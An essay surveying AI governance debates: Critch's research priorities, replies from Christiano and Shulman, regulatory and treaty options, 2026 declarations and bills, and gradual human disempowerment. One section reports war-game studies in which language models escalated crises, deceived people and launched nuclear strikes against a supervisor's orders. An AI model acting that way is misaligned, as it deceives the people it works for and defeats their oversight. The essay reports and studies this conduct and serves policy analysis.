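In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten established fields on how much new work in each would help to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each one was. He called the scores entirely subjective. Six of them, out of 10, show what he was looking for:

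| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Making AI developers and systems answerable for their effects | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to reach group decisions from individual preferences | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | Constraining systems so that their decisions treat people fairly | 6 | 3 |
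| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI agents that interact | 2 | 4 |
| Preference learning | Teaching AI what a person wants | 1 | 1 |

Preference learning scores so low because advertisers and product companies already pay for it. Critch thought the same of alignment research in general. He added that progress on alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them.

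He thought computer scientists could help most by preparing for what he called governance demands, meaning public and political pressure on companies to produce or avoid some large effect on society. Legislators rarely require something that looks technically impossible. A company can say a demand is unreasonable, and may even believe it, if the necessary algorithm is ten years away, but that excuse is harder to maintain once researchers have published a working version. In the check-in game, a researcher who showed that an outsider could verify a company's check-ins without reading its trade secrets would make the law easier to pass and enforce.

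This is partly why Critch rated interpretability so highly. He suspected that its most important use might be to help institutions understand one another, because companies and governments that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to each other, and it is hard to cooperate with an organisation whose behaviour outsiders can't predict or check. Most people instead want interpretability so that developers can understand their own systems.

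Computational social choice deals with what the parties should agree to. For example, a voting rule can combine the wishes of a thousand shareholders into a single instruction. Critch forecast that once companies could align AI with individual users, they would sell that ability widely, and society would become too fast and complicated for people to monitor. Algorithms would then have to hold other algorithms accountable under broadly accepted principles. He thought existing law was not ready for this, but was much better than the replacements computer scientists tend to propose.

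Kosoy and Shulman would leave much of this work to aligned AI. Critch called that a terrible idea, because people who had never worked on these questions could not tell whether the AI's answers were reasonable. This seems right for questions about how to divide power, where a persuasive wrong answer could be hard to spot. It is less convincing for narrow technical problems, such as designing a protocol for proving that a check-in took place, because people can often test a protocol they could not have invented.

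In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch described preventing harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result. He hoped for more work like *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), in which Allan Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers set out an agenda for AI that helps people and machines cooperate. He also wanted AI developers to learn from high-reliability organisations, whose procedures keep dangerous operations safe even as staff change.

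Critch offered the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out a deal automatically once its conditions are met, as a small existing example of a bargaining tool. Two boards could each deposit money that they would lose if they dropped their check-ins, so they would face a penalty without needing a government to impose it. The program would still need a trustworthy source of information about whether a check-in had happened, so it supplies *p* but not *q*. Critch thought blockchains showed how a technical idea can change the way people cooperate, though he did not think they would save the world.

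Clark and Hadfield propose regulatory markets, in which a government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy supervision from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, which might help them keep up with the technology, but they could also compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies, paid by the firms whose securities they rated, gave top grades to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The government would have to check results and withdraw licences from regulators that perform badly, so it would still need considerable expertise.

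Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, raised a broader version of this worry in a comment on Critch's 2020 post. He thought Critch treated demands for accountability as usually legitimate, when in practice an industry may capture its regulator and get rules that favor established companies over newcomers. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law, mainly because it began a process that gives the public some say over what technology companies may do. Filan doubted that the details of such laws would match what Europeans wanted. But he agreed that giving more people a say would probably reduce the risk of extinction, since nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased than a company's staff about how dangerous its product is.

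### Christiano's doubts about the research

Christiano doubted that computer scientists were the best people to solve the problems that would remain even with aligned AI. In a comment on Critch's post, he wrote that the obvious approach was to improve the relevant institutions directly, through work that anticipates AI but mostly would not look like AI research. He considered this one of the best things anyone could do for the world. He also favored making AI better at tasks that help guide society, relative to its other tasks.

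He also expected existing institutions to handle much of the problem. A company or government can use aligned AI just as a person can, and AI systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant "turns up the volume" on what each person is already doing, and could hasten a bad result as easily as a good one. He wanted systems that fit into society from the beginning, so that outsiders could see how they worked and tell that they were beneficial and fair. Otherwise people would fight about what the systems were doing, which would add to the competition.

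Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how companies decide when to release products. Critch thought that a company releases a system once it is reliable enough, so better reliability research leads to earlier releases without making the products much safer. Christiano suggested that a company weighs reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case some of the benefit of better research would be safer products. He pointed out that companies in the production web adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable, which doesn't fit a fixed standard of reliability. Critch expected companies to require only enough reliability for a system to benefit its own stakeholders, which could be far less than everyone else needs. They didn't settle the question, partly because much of the evidence is in companies' confidential plans.

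Critch's scores partly support Christiano. In 2020 Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, the field closest to automated bargaining, only 2 for helpfulness, although he gave it 6 for what it could teach researchers. He thought it would most likely be used to help companies run fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on cooperation among the machines could leave people out, if machines learned to deal with one another more easily than with humans. A commenter defended early experiments because they might reveal a harmful form of coordination unique to AI, which a specific regulation could then prevent. That justifies running some experiments but not making them the centre of the programme. Critch's case is stronger for verification and accountability, where both governments and rival companies could use a working method.

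### How AI agents behave as rivals

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two studies that put language models in charge of rival powers to see whether they would keep the peace. In the earlier one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for simulated nations. The agents could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and a separate model simulated the consequences. All five models showed a statistically significant initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases.

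Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, o1 and o3-mini. In their simulations, models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to. Some carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

A model that launches missiles against its supervisor's orders is not trying to do what its principal wants, so this part of the result supports Christiano's priorities at least as much as Critch's. The escalation Rivera and colleagues found is closer to Critch's concern, since an agent can make a crisis worse while doing its best for its own side. But the crises were fictional, and the models are several generations old as of late 2026. A tendency to escalate in a war game is also weak evidence about whether automated companies would honour a safety agreement.

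Cooperation among AI agents is not always good, either. In the check-in game, two agents that trusted each other could help their boards keep supervision in place. The same agents could also agree to raise prices, which would benefit both companies at their customers' expense. An experiment that measured only how often agents cooperate would count these as equal successes. A useful experiment would also record how the agreement affects people outside it and whether the agents' principals can see its terms.

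### Legal tools and how companies could evade them

Courts would struggle with a failure that no single party caused. Critch observed in 2020 that legal systems can more easily define and punish a harm with one responsible party than a harm that several parties produce together. If a thousand companies each use a little too much water, a farmer with a dry well may have nobody in particular to sue. Governments would therefore need rules that apply before the damage is done, and companies would have reasons to get around them.

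The most direct rule would require a named person to approve every dismissal, large loan or major purchase. This would slow the fastest companies and ensure that someone can still refuse. But a company could comply by hiring people to click "approve". Someone approving 4,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about seven seconds for each, and will soon agree with the software almost every time. The government could limit the number of approvals per person, but that would make each decision more expensive and give the company a stronger reason to pretend that several decisions are one. And as Critch's war story shows, a person who receives false information may do no better than a machine.

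Limits on AI autonomy and ownership would apply to the organisation as a whole. A law might bar software from holding shares, land or bank accounts, and require every company to have human directors with the power to switch its systems off. That would block an important step in the fast version of the production web, where an autonomous organisation buys controlling shares in large property companies. An organisation could easily evade such a law by finding a person who will sign whatever the software recommends, as people already do for shell companies. Land registries and banks can check who owns something much more easily than who makes the decisions. A company could also register in a country without such limits.

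A tax on unsupervised automation would reduce the profit from dropping check-ins, like a fine that every company pays without having to be caught. A broader tax on AI profits would be simpler to collect but would do less to encourage supervision, because companies that kept their check-ins would pay it equally. (The case for preserving human leverage covers what governments do with the revenue.) Companies could move their profits abroad or argue about what counts as automation. Christiano thought taxes were oddly absent from Critch's production web scenario. Ordinary taxes already move far more money from those who reinvest everything to those who spend than a company could gain by neglecting human needs. He guessed that Critch was imagining low-tax countries outcompeting others, but expected that to happen even more slowly.

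Governments could also help by exempting safety agreements from competition law, so that rivals could legally promise to supervise their AI or to wait for a test before expanding its powers. Critch cited antitrust law as one reason that boards might fail to agree to keep their check-ins. Even with an exemption, each board in the check-in game would gain by breaking its promise unless the agreement included inspections and a penalty that a court would enforce. Companies could also use safety as a pretext for limiting output and raising prices. Requiring them to publish their agreements and get each one approved would make that harder.

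Governments need treaties to deal with foreign rivals. Fujimoto and Benz explain how inspectors verified a 1987 treaty that banned one type of Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. The two carried different warheads, so experts built a device that told them apart by their neutron emissions. Any trained inspector could repeat the measurement. Nothing comparable exists for AI, because researchers can't yet look inside a model and produce evidence about its future behaviour that all experts would accept. AI is also harder to regulate by treaty because private companies lead its development, it needs less visible infrastructure than nuclear weapons do, and it can change a great deal during negotiations.

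A treaty requiring human check-ins on AI might be somewhat easier to verify than one about the models themselves. Inspectors could interview directors, look at records and ask for an unannounced demonstration that people can stop the software. They would have to prove only that someone was still supervising the AI, not that the AI was safe. But a determined government could stage all this, and would be most tempted to do so in its military, where inspectors have the least access.

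### Could a few powerful states impose restraint?

Shulman was fairly optimistic about agreement, provided that alignment works. He pointed out in 2021 that the United States had an economy of over $20 trillion, that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together had over $40 trillion, and that China had over $14 trillion. He put the world economy at over $130 trillion, but that figure, unlike the others, appears to be adjusted for local prices. At market exchange rates the world economy was closer to $85 trillion in 2020, which strengthens his point that economic power is concentrated in a few countries. AI and computing were even more concentrated, with only a couple of leading chip firms.

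These governments already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would tell each leader that an unregulated race was likely to kill everyone, including the leader. Shulman thought a handful of states could then force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain with one another and far enough ahead of everyone else to keep their lead despite a large loss of efficiency. He thought leaders would have a strong selfish interest in restraint, as they do in avoiding nuclear war, unlike in climate policy, where the benefits of restraint are spread thinly over the world and the future.

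The check-in game can be changed to show why the number of players matters. Suppose a player gains 1 by dropping its check-ins, but adds *r* to the probability of a catastrophe in which it would lose 1,000. It should keep them whenever 1,000*r* is greater than 1. If two superpowers would together create a 20% risk, each adds 10% and has an expected loss of 100, so either would be foolish to drop its check-ins. If 10,000 companies would together create the same risk, each adds only 0.002% and has an expected loss of 0.02, so it gains by going ahead. A superpower that understands the danger may therefore restrain itself and its companies, even if those companies also understand the danger and might otherwise go ahead.

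Critch doubted that leaders would notice in time. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group emerges that cares mainly about efficient business, and its methods make that country more productive. The change is too gradual for any leader to call a meeting about it. By the time the rival country feels threatened, the first country's leaders can no longer restrain the group, and the rival lets a similar group develop. No one ever faces a clear choice between slowing down and dying. In 2021, Critch personally estimated at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. He gave higher estimates in 2024.

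Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also said his argument would fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. His reasoning works best for dangers that come with a recognisable warning, and the danger in Critch's story does not. Honest advisers would help, since they could notice a trend that people had missed, but someone would have to ask them about it and then act during an economic boom.

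The nuclear comparison has been less reassuring since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Some strategists have proposed restraint without any agreement. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Fujimoto and Benz discuss, each state would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Sabotage might deter a single large project, but it is hard to see what a government would attack if the danger came from thousands of ordinary companies, including its own.

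### Rules and agreements in late 2026

The most prominent recent agreement among companies and governments is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026. That day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and left the text open to new endorsements. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the governments and omitted Japan's Sakana AI from the companies, making nine of each.

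The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to share information about serious incidents and to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models.

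In the terms of the check-in game, most of this could raise the chance that someone notices a problem, but the declaration sets no penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that it also sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussion, so the declaration does not cover some of the world's largest developers. It also concentrates on the safety of AI models, and does not limit how much of its management an ordinary company may hand over to them.

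Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. A treaty would need common verification methods most of all. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to pursue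 his request.

The industry is divided over whether to slow down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. The first group may see something like the check-in game, in which everybody would gain from an agreement, while the second may not think that slowing down is worth 3. An agreement that makes promises easier to trust would help the first group but do little to persuade the second. In September, President Donald Trump brought top executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

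Congress has considered much stronger measures but has not passed them. In mid-September, the Senate had no timetable for voting on John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set out their ban along with plans for a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

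*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals available by 4 December: a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Separately, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

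Blocking a model is a much larger penalty than anything in the Paris Call. If the law covered every model sold in the United States, it would also apply to foreign developers, which would partly solve the problem of rivals the rules don't cover. But if Critch is right that the danger comes from what companies do with models after they are approved, a regulator that tests models one at a time could approve every model in the production web and still miss it. The regulator would also need authority over how companies use the models, including whether their boards still hold check-ins.

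## The case for preserving human economic and political leverage

A law that keeps people in charge of AI does little good if the government stops caring whether anyone obeys it. Kulveit and colleagues think this might well happen, because much of governments' concern for citizens comes from needing them. They want to protect human influence before that need disappears, and to find something that could replace the need.

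### Why institutions serve people

Much of people's influence over institutions comes from doing the work that keeps them running. A tax office can't collect taxes if its clerks stay at home, and a general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

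Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments' dependence on human labour has put some limit on how badly they treat people, and that AI could remove that limit. Governments needed people to farm, fight and keep records, which left people some influence, and a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This dependence didn't guarantee decent treatment, since governments that relied on human labour still seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide.

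Earlier machines usually took over particular tasks and left people free to learn others. A sufficiently general AI system could learn those too. This could happen gradually, but only if AI keeps improving until it is cheaper or better than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption that gradual scenarios share. If progress stopped while AI still needed human partners, people would keep much of their leverage.

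Once AI can do a job better than people, an employer who keeps people in it risks losing to a competitor who doesn't. The expectation that AI will improve can push people out of work years earlier. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks investors will eventually stop funding universities because automated alternatives offer better returns. Fewer people would then learn the skills that might have kept them employable. AI could also worsen existing bad incentives, for example by helping a company that already profits from an addictive product make it more addictive.

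People who lose bargaining power at work can normally turn to politics, but automation may weaken them there too. Suppose an automated industry grows rich and spends some of its profits on lobbying against limits on automation. The government comes to rely on that industry for revenue. It also uses AI to shape public opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. Each loss removes something people might have used to reverse the others, so Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that people who noticed the process would stop it.

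This argument is strongest for leverage that depends on refusing to work or fight, and weaker for elections, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. The history of oil states and of people who live on capital income provides some evidence on whether elections and property rights would keep working without economic leverage behind them.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people mainly because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies have done their employees' laundry because programmers were hard to replace. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of these incentives once AI supplies the revenue instead. The name comes from the "resource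 curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

Drago and Laine expect large office-based companies to stop hiring junior staff first, and then to replace people layer by layer up to the chief executive. A few boards might find that their company performs best with no human employees. Drago and Laine call this last step their most speculative, and think that taste, local knowledge and the ability to plan years ahead might keep human chief executives useful.

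AI could be a worse resource curse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. Many people reply that customers will always want humans in some jobs. Drago and Laine agree that parents may want human teachers, but ask who will have a reason to fund the schools. Companies could lose their ordinary customers and still trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another, much as they do in the production web scenario.

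They also borrow a historical argument from MacInnes and colleagues about how technology affects who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron could equip much larger armies, so power spread to more people. Cheap autonomous drones might reverse this by letting a government fight without its population, and might also make armed revolt hopeless.

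Drago and Laine propose preventing AI catastrophes through better defences, spreading AI widely, and making institutions more democratic. The defences include alignment research, more secure software and screening of DNA orders for dangerous pathogens. They hope these defences will reduce the pressure to put AI under the control of one government or company, because they consider that concentration most likely to cause the curse.

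Drago and Laine's support for decentralising AI puts them at odds with people who want governments to slow it down. They worry mostly about a few powerful organisations that no longer need everyone else, so they count decentralisation as protection. Widely available AI gives more people a share of its benefits, but it also gives more companies the means to automate and undercut their rivals. Someone more worried about the production web could therefore see decentralisation as another source of competitive pressure.

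### When the state replaces wages

The obvious response to mass unemployment is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can shift the burden from one institution to another. People no longer need the labour market to work for them, but they need the state to work for them much more than before. Invented figures for one citizen show what changes:

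| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 40,000 | 0 |
| Tax on the wage | 10,000 | 0 |
| Payment from the state | 0 | 30,000 |
| Citizen's income after tax | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| State's net revenue from the citizen | 10,000 | −30,000 |

The citizen has as much to spend as before. But driving her away would once have cost the government 10,000 a year, and now it would save 30,000. The government may still treat her well because it has to win elections or because its leaders are decent, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

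Duvenaud expects the politics of such a society to be unpleasant. In an interview recorded in August 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that people living on a fixed pot of public money gain by taking a larger share from somebody else. They would also have far more time to protest. He imagines a government restricting civil liberties because it can't cope with a third of the population agitating full-time and no longer needs those people to get to work. He conceded that citizens could instead campaign together for a larger pot, which would benefit all of them.

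The case for preserving people's leverage is compatible with giving money to the unemployed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of gradual disempowerment in which people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford to survive. In that version, much of the risk management has to happen in society, including by meeting people's needs. A state income could prevent starvation, but it wouldn't restore the influence people had as workers.

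Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and must pay citizens a fixed percentage, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. A government could still break either rule, but it would have to do so openly, which is harder than letting an annual payment fall behind the cost of living. The best time to set up such a fund is while politicians still need workers' taxes and cooperation.

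### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues group possible responses into four kinds, beginning with measurement. For the economy, they propose tracking the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. Cultural measures would include how much popular content AI produces and how deep people's relationships with AI become. In politics, researchers could track AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

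Statistical agencies could collect some of the data on human economic and political leverage, but companies would have to disclose how they make decisions. Drago and Laine suggest a simpler warning sign, the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies and the businesses that support them. Corporate taxes of every kind made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If that share rose far above its usual level while income taxes shrank, the government would have less financial reason to care about workers.

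Duvenaud described a more ambitious project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index. Deger Turan, another of Kulveit's co-authors and chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working on it with Kulveit and others. They want to turn vague claims about loss of control into precise questions that experts and skilled forecasters can answer. A sceptic could then register a probability without writing a paper.

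Good questions have proved hard to find. Duvenaud once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a sharp fall might mean people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting one another, but it might also mean public health had improved. Similarly, someone who relies on AI for every decision could be getting more of what she wants or losing the ability to choose for herself. Duvenaud compares people in this position to a turkey that gets more evidence of the farmer's kindness every day until the farmer kills it.

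People would also have reasons to manipulate the index. Duvenaud expects that if a country promised at least 10% of national income to humans, hybrids of people and AI might claim to be human. The official share could then stay high while ordinary people received very little. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a compound measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. This measure could help detect power concentration, but it might not detect humanity as a whole losing influence if the balance among companies and governments hardly changed.

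Testing whether people can still use their influence might be more informative than tracking employment figures, because it would measure their ability to change course more directly. A city could ask its officials to overturn a sample of AI decisions, and record how long this took and whether services kept running. Such exercises would cost money, and officials could rehearse for them.

### Limiting what AI may control

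Kulveit and colleagues also consider direct limits on AI. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's autonomy in some fields and stop it from owning assets. They could tax AI revenue progressively and spend the money on redistribution and on subsidies for human work in important sectors. Members of the public could refuse to deal with AI that operates without enough accountability.

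Subsidies work best when the main advantage of AI is its price. If a human caseworker costs 55,000 a year more than software, a grant of 55,000 removes the employer's reason to replace her. A grant helps much less if the software also makes better decisions, because few patients would accept a worse diagnosis to keep a doctor employed. Public pressure also has limits. A family can insist on a human priest, but it can't do the same for the shipping of its furniture because it doesn't know who arranged it.

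Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards and serving as senior executives. They admit this sounds silly now, but want to establish the principle before companies have a strong reason to resist it.

Some AI-run businesses may never register as companies. Duvenaud expects that every month somebody will give an AI system a bitcoin wallet and tell it to make money. He said that attempts to build decentralised autonomous organisations generally fail, but that an organisation that succeeded could sustain itself and be very hard to shut down. A ban on AI directors wouldn't affect a business that has no directors, so governments would have to act through the companies that supply its computing power and exchange its money.

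Kulveit and colleagues admit that limits of this sort will mostly be stopgaps. The limits sacrifice some of the value AI could create, and the more they sacrifice, the more people gain by getting around them. A country that enforces them strictly may also fall behind one that doesn't. These problems get worse as AI improves, so a rule that sacrifices little value today could sacrifice a great deal later.

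In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tried to estimate how long ordinary safeguards might delay disempowerment by simulating institutions that respond to visible crises, neglect slower problems and hand more of their work to AI. Without safeguards, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. When people could contest AI decisions and long-term problems got a guaranteed minimum of attention, this took 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on the equations Sahoo chose, so they make his argument precise but are not a forecast. Even so, an extra decade or more would be valuable if people used it to build lasting protections.

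### Strengthening human influence

Many of the more promising proposals would use AI to help people keep up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent individuals accurately and can act as fast as other AI. A tenant's delegate might read every planning proposal in her city, tell her which ones affect her home and negotiate changes with the developer's AI. Legislators could consult millions of delegates in an afternoon and learn far more than they would from an opinion poll.

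Developers would need to build delegates that know their users well without leaking what they know. Legislators would have to decide when a delegate may speak or sign for somebody. Most people have no opinion on most planning proposals, so a delegate would often have to guess. It could then become hard to tell whether it was reporting its user's views or forming them. It would have to consult its user on important questions, which would slow it down.

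Citizens might also get worse AI delegates than the government does. Duvenaud doubts that states would let the public have AI capable of organising a coup or even a really effective protest. He expects political fights over AI constitutions like Claude's. A politician could please a group of supporters by adding an instruction for every AI system to put that group first. He thinks these documents deserve the same serious deliberation as national constitutions.

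If people ran AI on their own computers, a government would have a harder time rewriting the instructions of their AI delegates. But the same freedom could help someone build a biological weapon, which also worries Duvenaud. He said he would be far more hopeful if somebody found a technical way to give everyone open AI while blocking its most destructive uses.

Having a delegate who argues well for you doesn't give you bargaining power. Drago and Laine try to address this lack of leverage by giving people AI agents that earn money for them. Each agent would use its owner's knowledge, judgement and taste, and the state would tax the owner's income as it taxes wages today. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago has co-founded Workshop Labs, a company taking a privacy-preserving approach. Duvenaud, who advises the company,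 explained that customers would upload their data to a secure system, pay for hosting and keep what their personalised AI earned.

The plan depends on personal knowledge staying valuable. A plumber who knows every old building in her town could probably sell that knowledge for a while, even to people with a much more capable general AI. Duvenaud accepts that such data will eventually be worth roughly nothing. By then people might own enough of the AI economy to live on, but they would lose the leverage that comes from being needed.

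Democratic institutions would have to get faster as well. If a ministry uses AI to rewrite its benefit rules every week, a court that takes a year to hear a case will be judging a policy that has changed about fifty times. Drago and Laine want faster courts and legislatures so that the executive doesn't become the only branch able to act. They also recommend tools like Talk to the City, an early project to collect detailed views from many people. Kulveit and colleagues would require AI's work in law and science to stay understandable to people, although this gets more expensive as the work gets more complicated.

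Sahoo wants some decisions to stay slow because he thinks people lose the ability to deliberate if they never practise it. This is compatible with acting quickly against harm if institutions set different speeds for different decisions. A court could suspend a harmful AI decision within hours, while a proposal to hand a government function to AI permanently could require months of human debate.

Kulveit and colleagues also want institutions that would keep serving people who had become economically obsolete. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for agencies that work on long-term problems. Politicians could change these budgets only by supermajority and could not divert them during a crisis. Sahoo also proposes capital controls and limits on corporate political speech, to make it harder to turn economic power into political power. But Sahoo fears that AI will still be enforcing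 the values of 2026 in 2050, and rules that are hard to repeal could lock in those values too. And if machines have replaced all the soldiers, judges and officials, enforcing the constitution will depend on whoever controls those machines.

Better forecasting could help people act before it is too late. Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models, and others to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. They can ask it about the 1940s, compare its predictions with what happened and improve the method before applying it to the future. He also supports faster work on tools for cooperation, but warns that AI systems will be able to use them more easily than people will. For example, a tool for making binding agreements could help citizens organise, but it could also help automated companies operate without them.

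### Aligning whole societies

Each of these measures can fail if another part of society undermines it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping an entire system of people, institutions and AI working for humans. They suggest drawing on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. Nobody has much idea yet what a successful version would look like. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one, including them, has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

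In 2025 Duvenaud helped organise a conference on whether there are any good, stable arrangements for society after AGI. One speaker argued that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another researcher replied with a mathematical model in which two rival powers could reach a stable balance and still spend heavily on welfare. Duvenaud thought nobody had a decisive answer, but he was pleased that the first speaker's claim was clear enough to rebut. If the two-power result also holds in more realistic models, it would support Shulman's hope that a few strong states could restrain competition.

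Researchers can also use language models to simulate a village or small economy and observe which arrangements last. These simulations are still very crude. They could help reject a bad proposal with little effort, for instance if simulated officials immediately found a way to stop paying citizens, but success in a simulated village would be weak evidence that a proposal would work in a real country.

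In the same interview, Duvenaud put the chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%, mainly because he expects competition to prevail. He would still not move everybody onto this problem. He considers ordinary research on losing control of AI massively underfunded. He thinks research on aligning civilisation is even more neglected relative to its importance, but concedes that it is much harder to make progress on. That difficulty matters because adding a researcher to a neglected problem helps only if she can find something useful to do.

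### Does it waste AI's benefits?

If AI can do a job better, keeping a person in it makes everyone else worse off. A government would struggle to defend protecting human doctors' jobs if doing so led to thousands of misdiagnoses. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI sacrifice value, so the case for limits depends on how much influence people would keep in return.

The cost of a rule that preserves human leverage depends greatly on whether it lowers output once or slows growth every year. In an economy growing at 10% a year, a one-off loss of 5% sets output back by just over six months. A rule that cuts growth from 10% to 8% costs less at first, but after twenty years the economy is 31% smaller than it would have been. Requiring human approval for a few major decisions is probably closer to a one-off loss, and banning AI from scientific research closer to a cut in growth.

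Suppose people have a 50% chance of keeping control of their future, and a set of protections would permanently cost 5% of its value. If a future without human control is worth nothing, the protections are worthwhile when they raise that chance by more than 2.6 percentage points, since

0.95 × (0.5 + 0.026) ≈ 0.5.

If people would live well without control, and that future is worth 80% as much as one where they keep it, the protections have to raise the chance that people keep control by about 24 percentage points to be worth adopting. So two people can agree on what a policy would achieve and still disagree about whether it is worth adopting, because one cares much more about being in control than about being comfortable.

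The objection is also stronger against preserving jobs than against preserving power. People can own shares, vote and dismiss an automated manager without doing the manager's work. Sahoo would keep humans involved in some decisions even when AI decides better, because people who never govern may forget how. This is a reason for people to keep practising on decisions that matter, but it doesn't justify keeping millions of them in jobs that teach them nothing about running a society.

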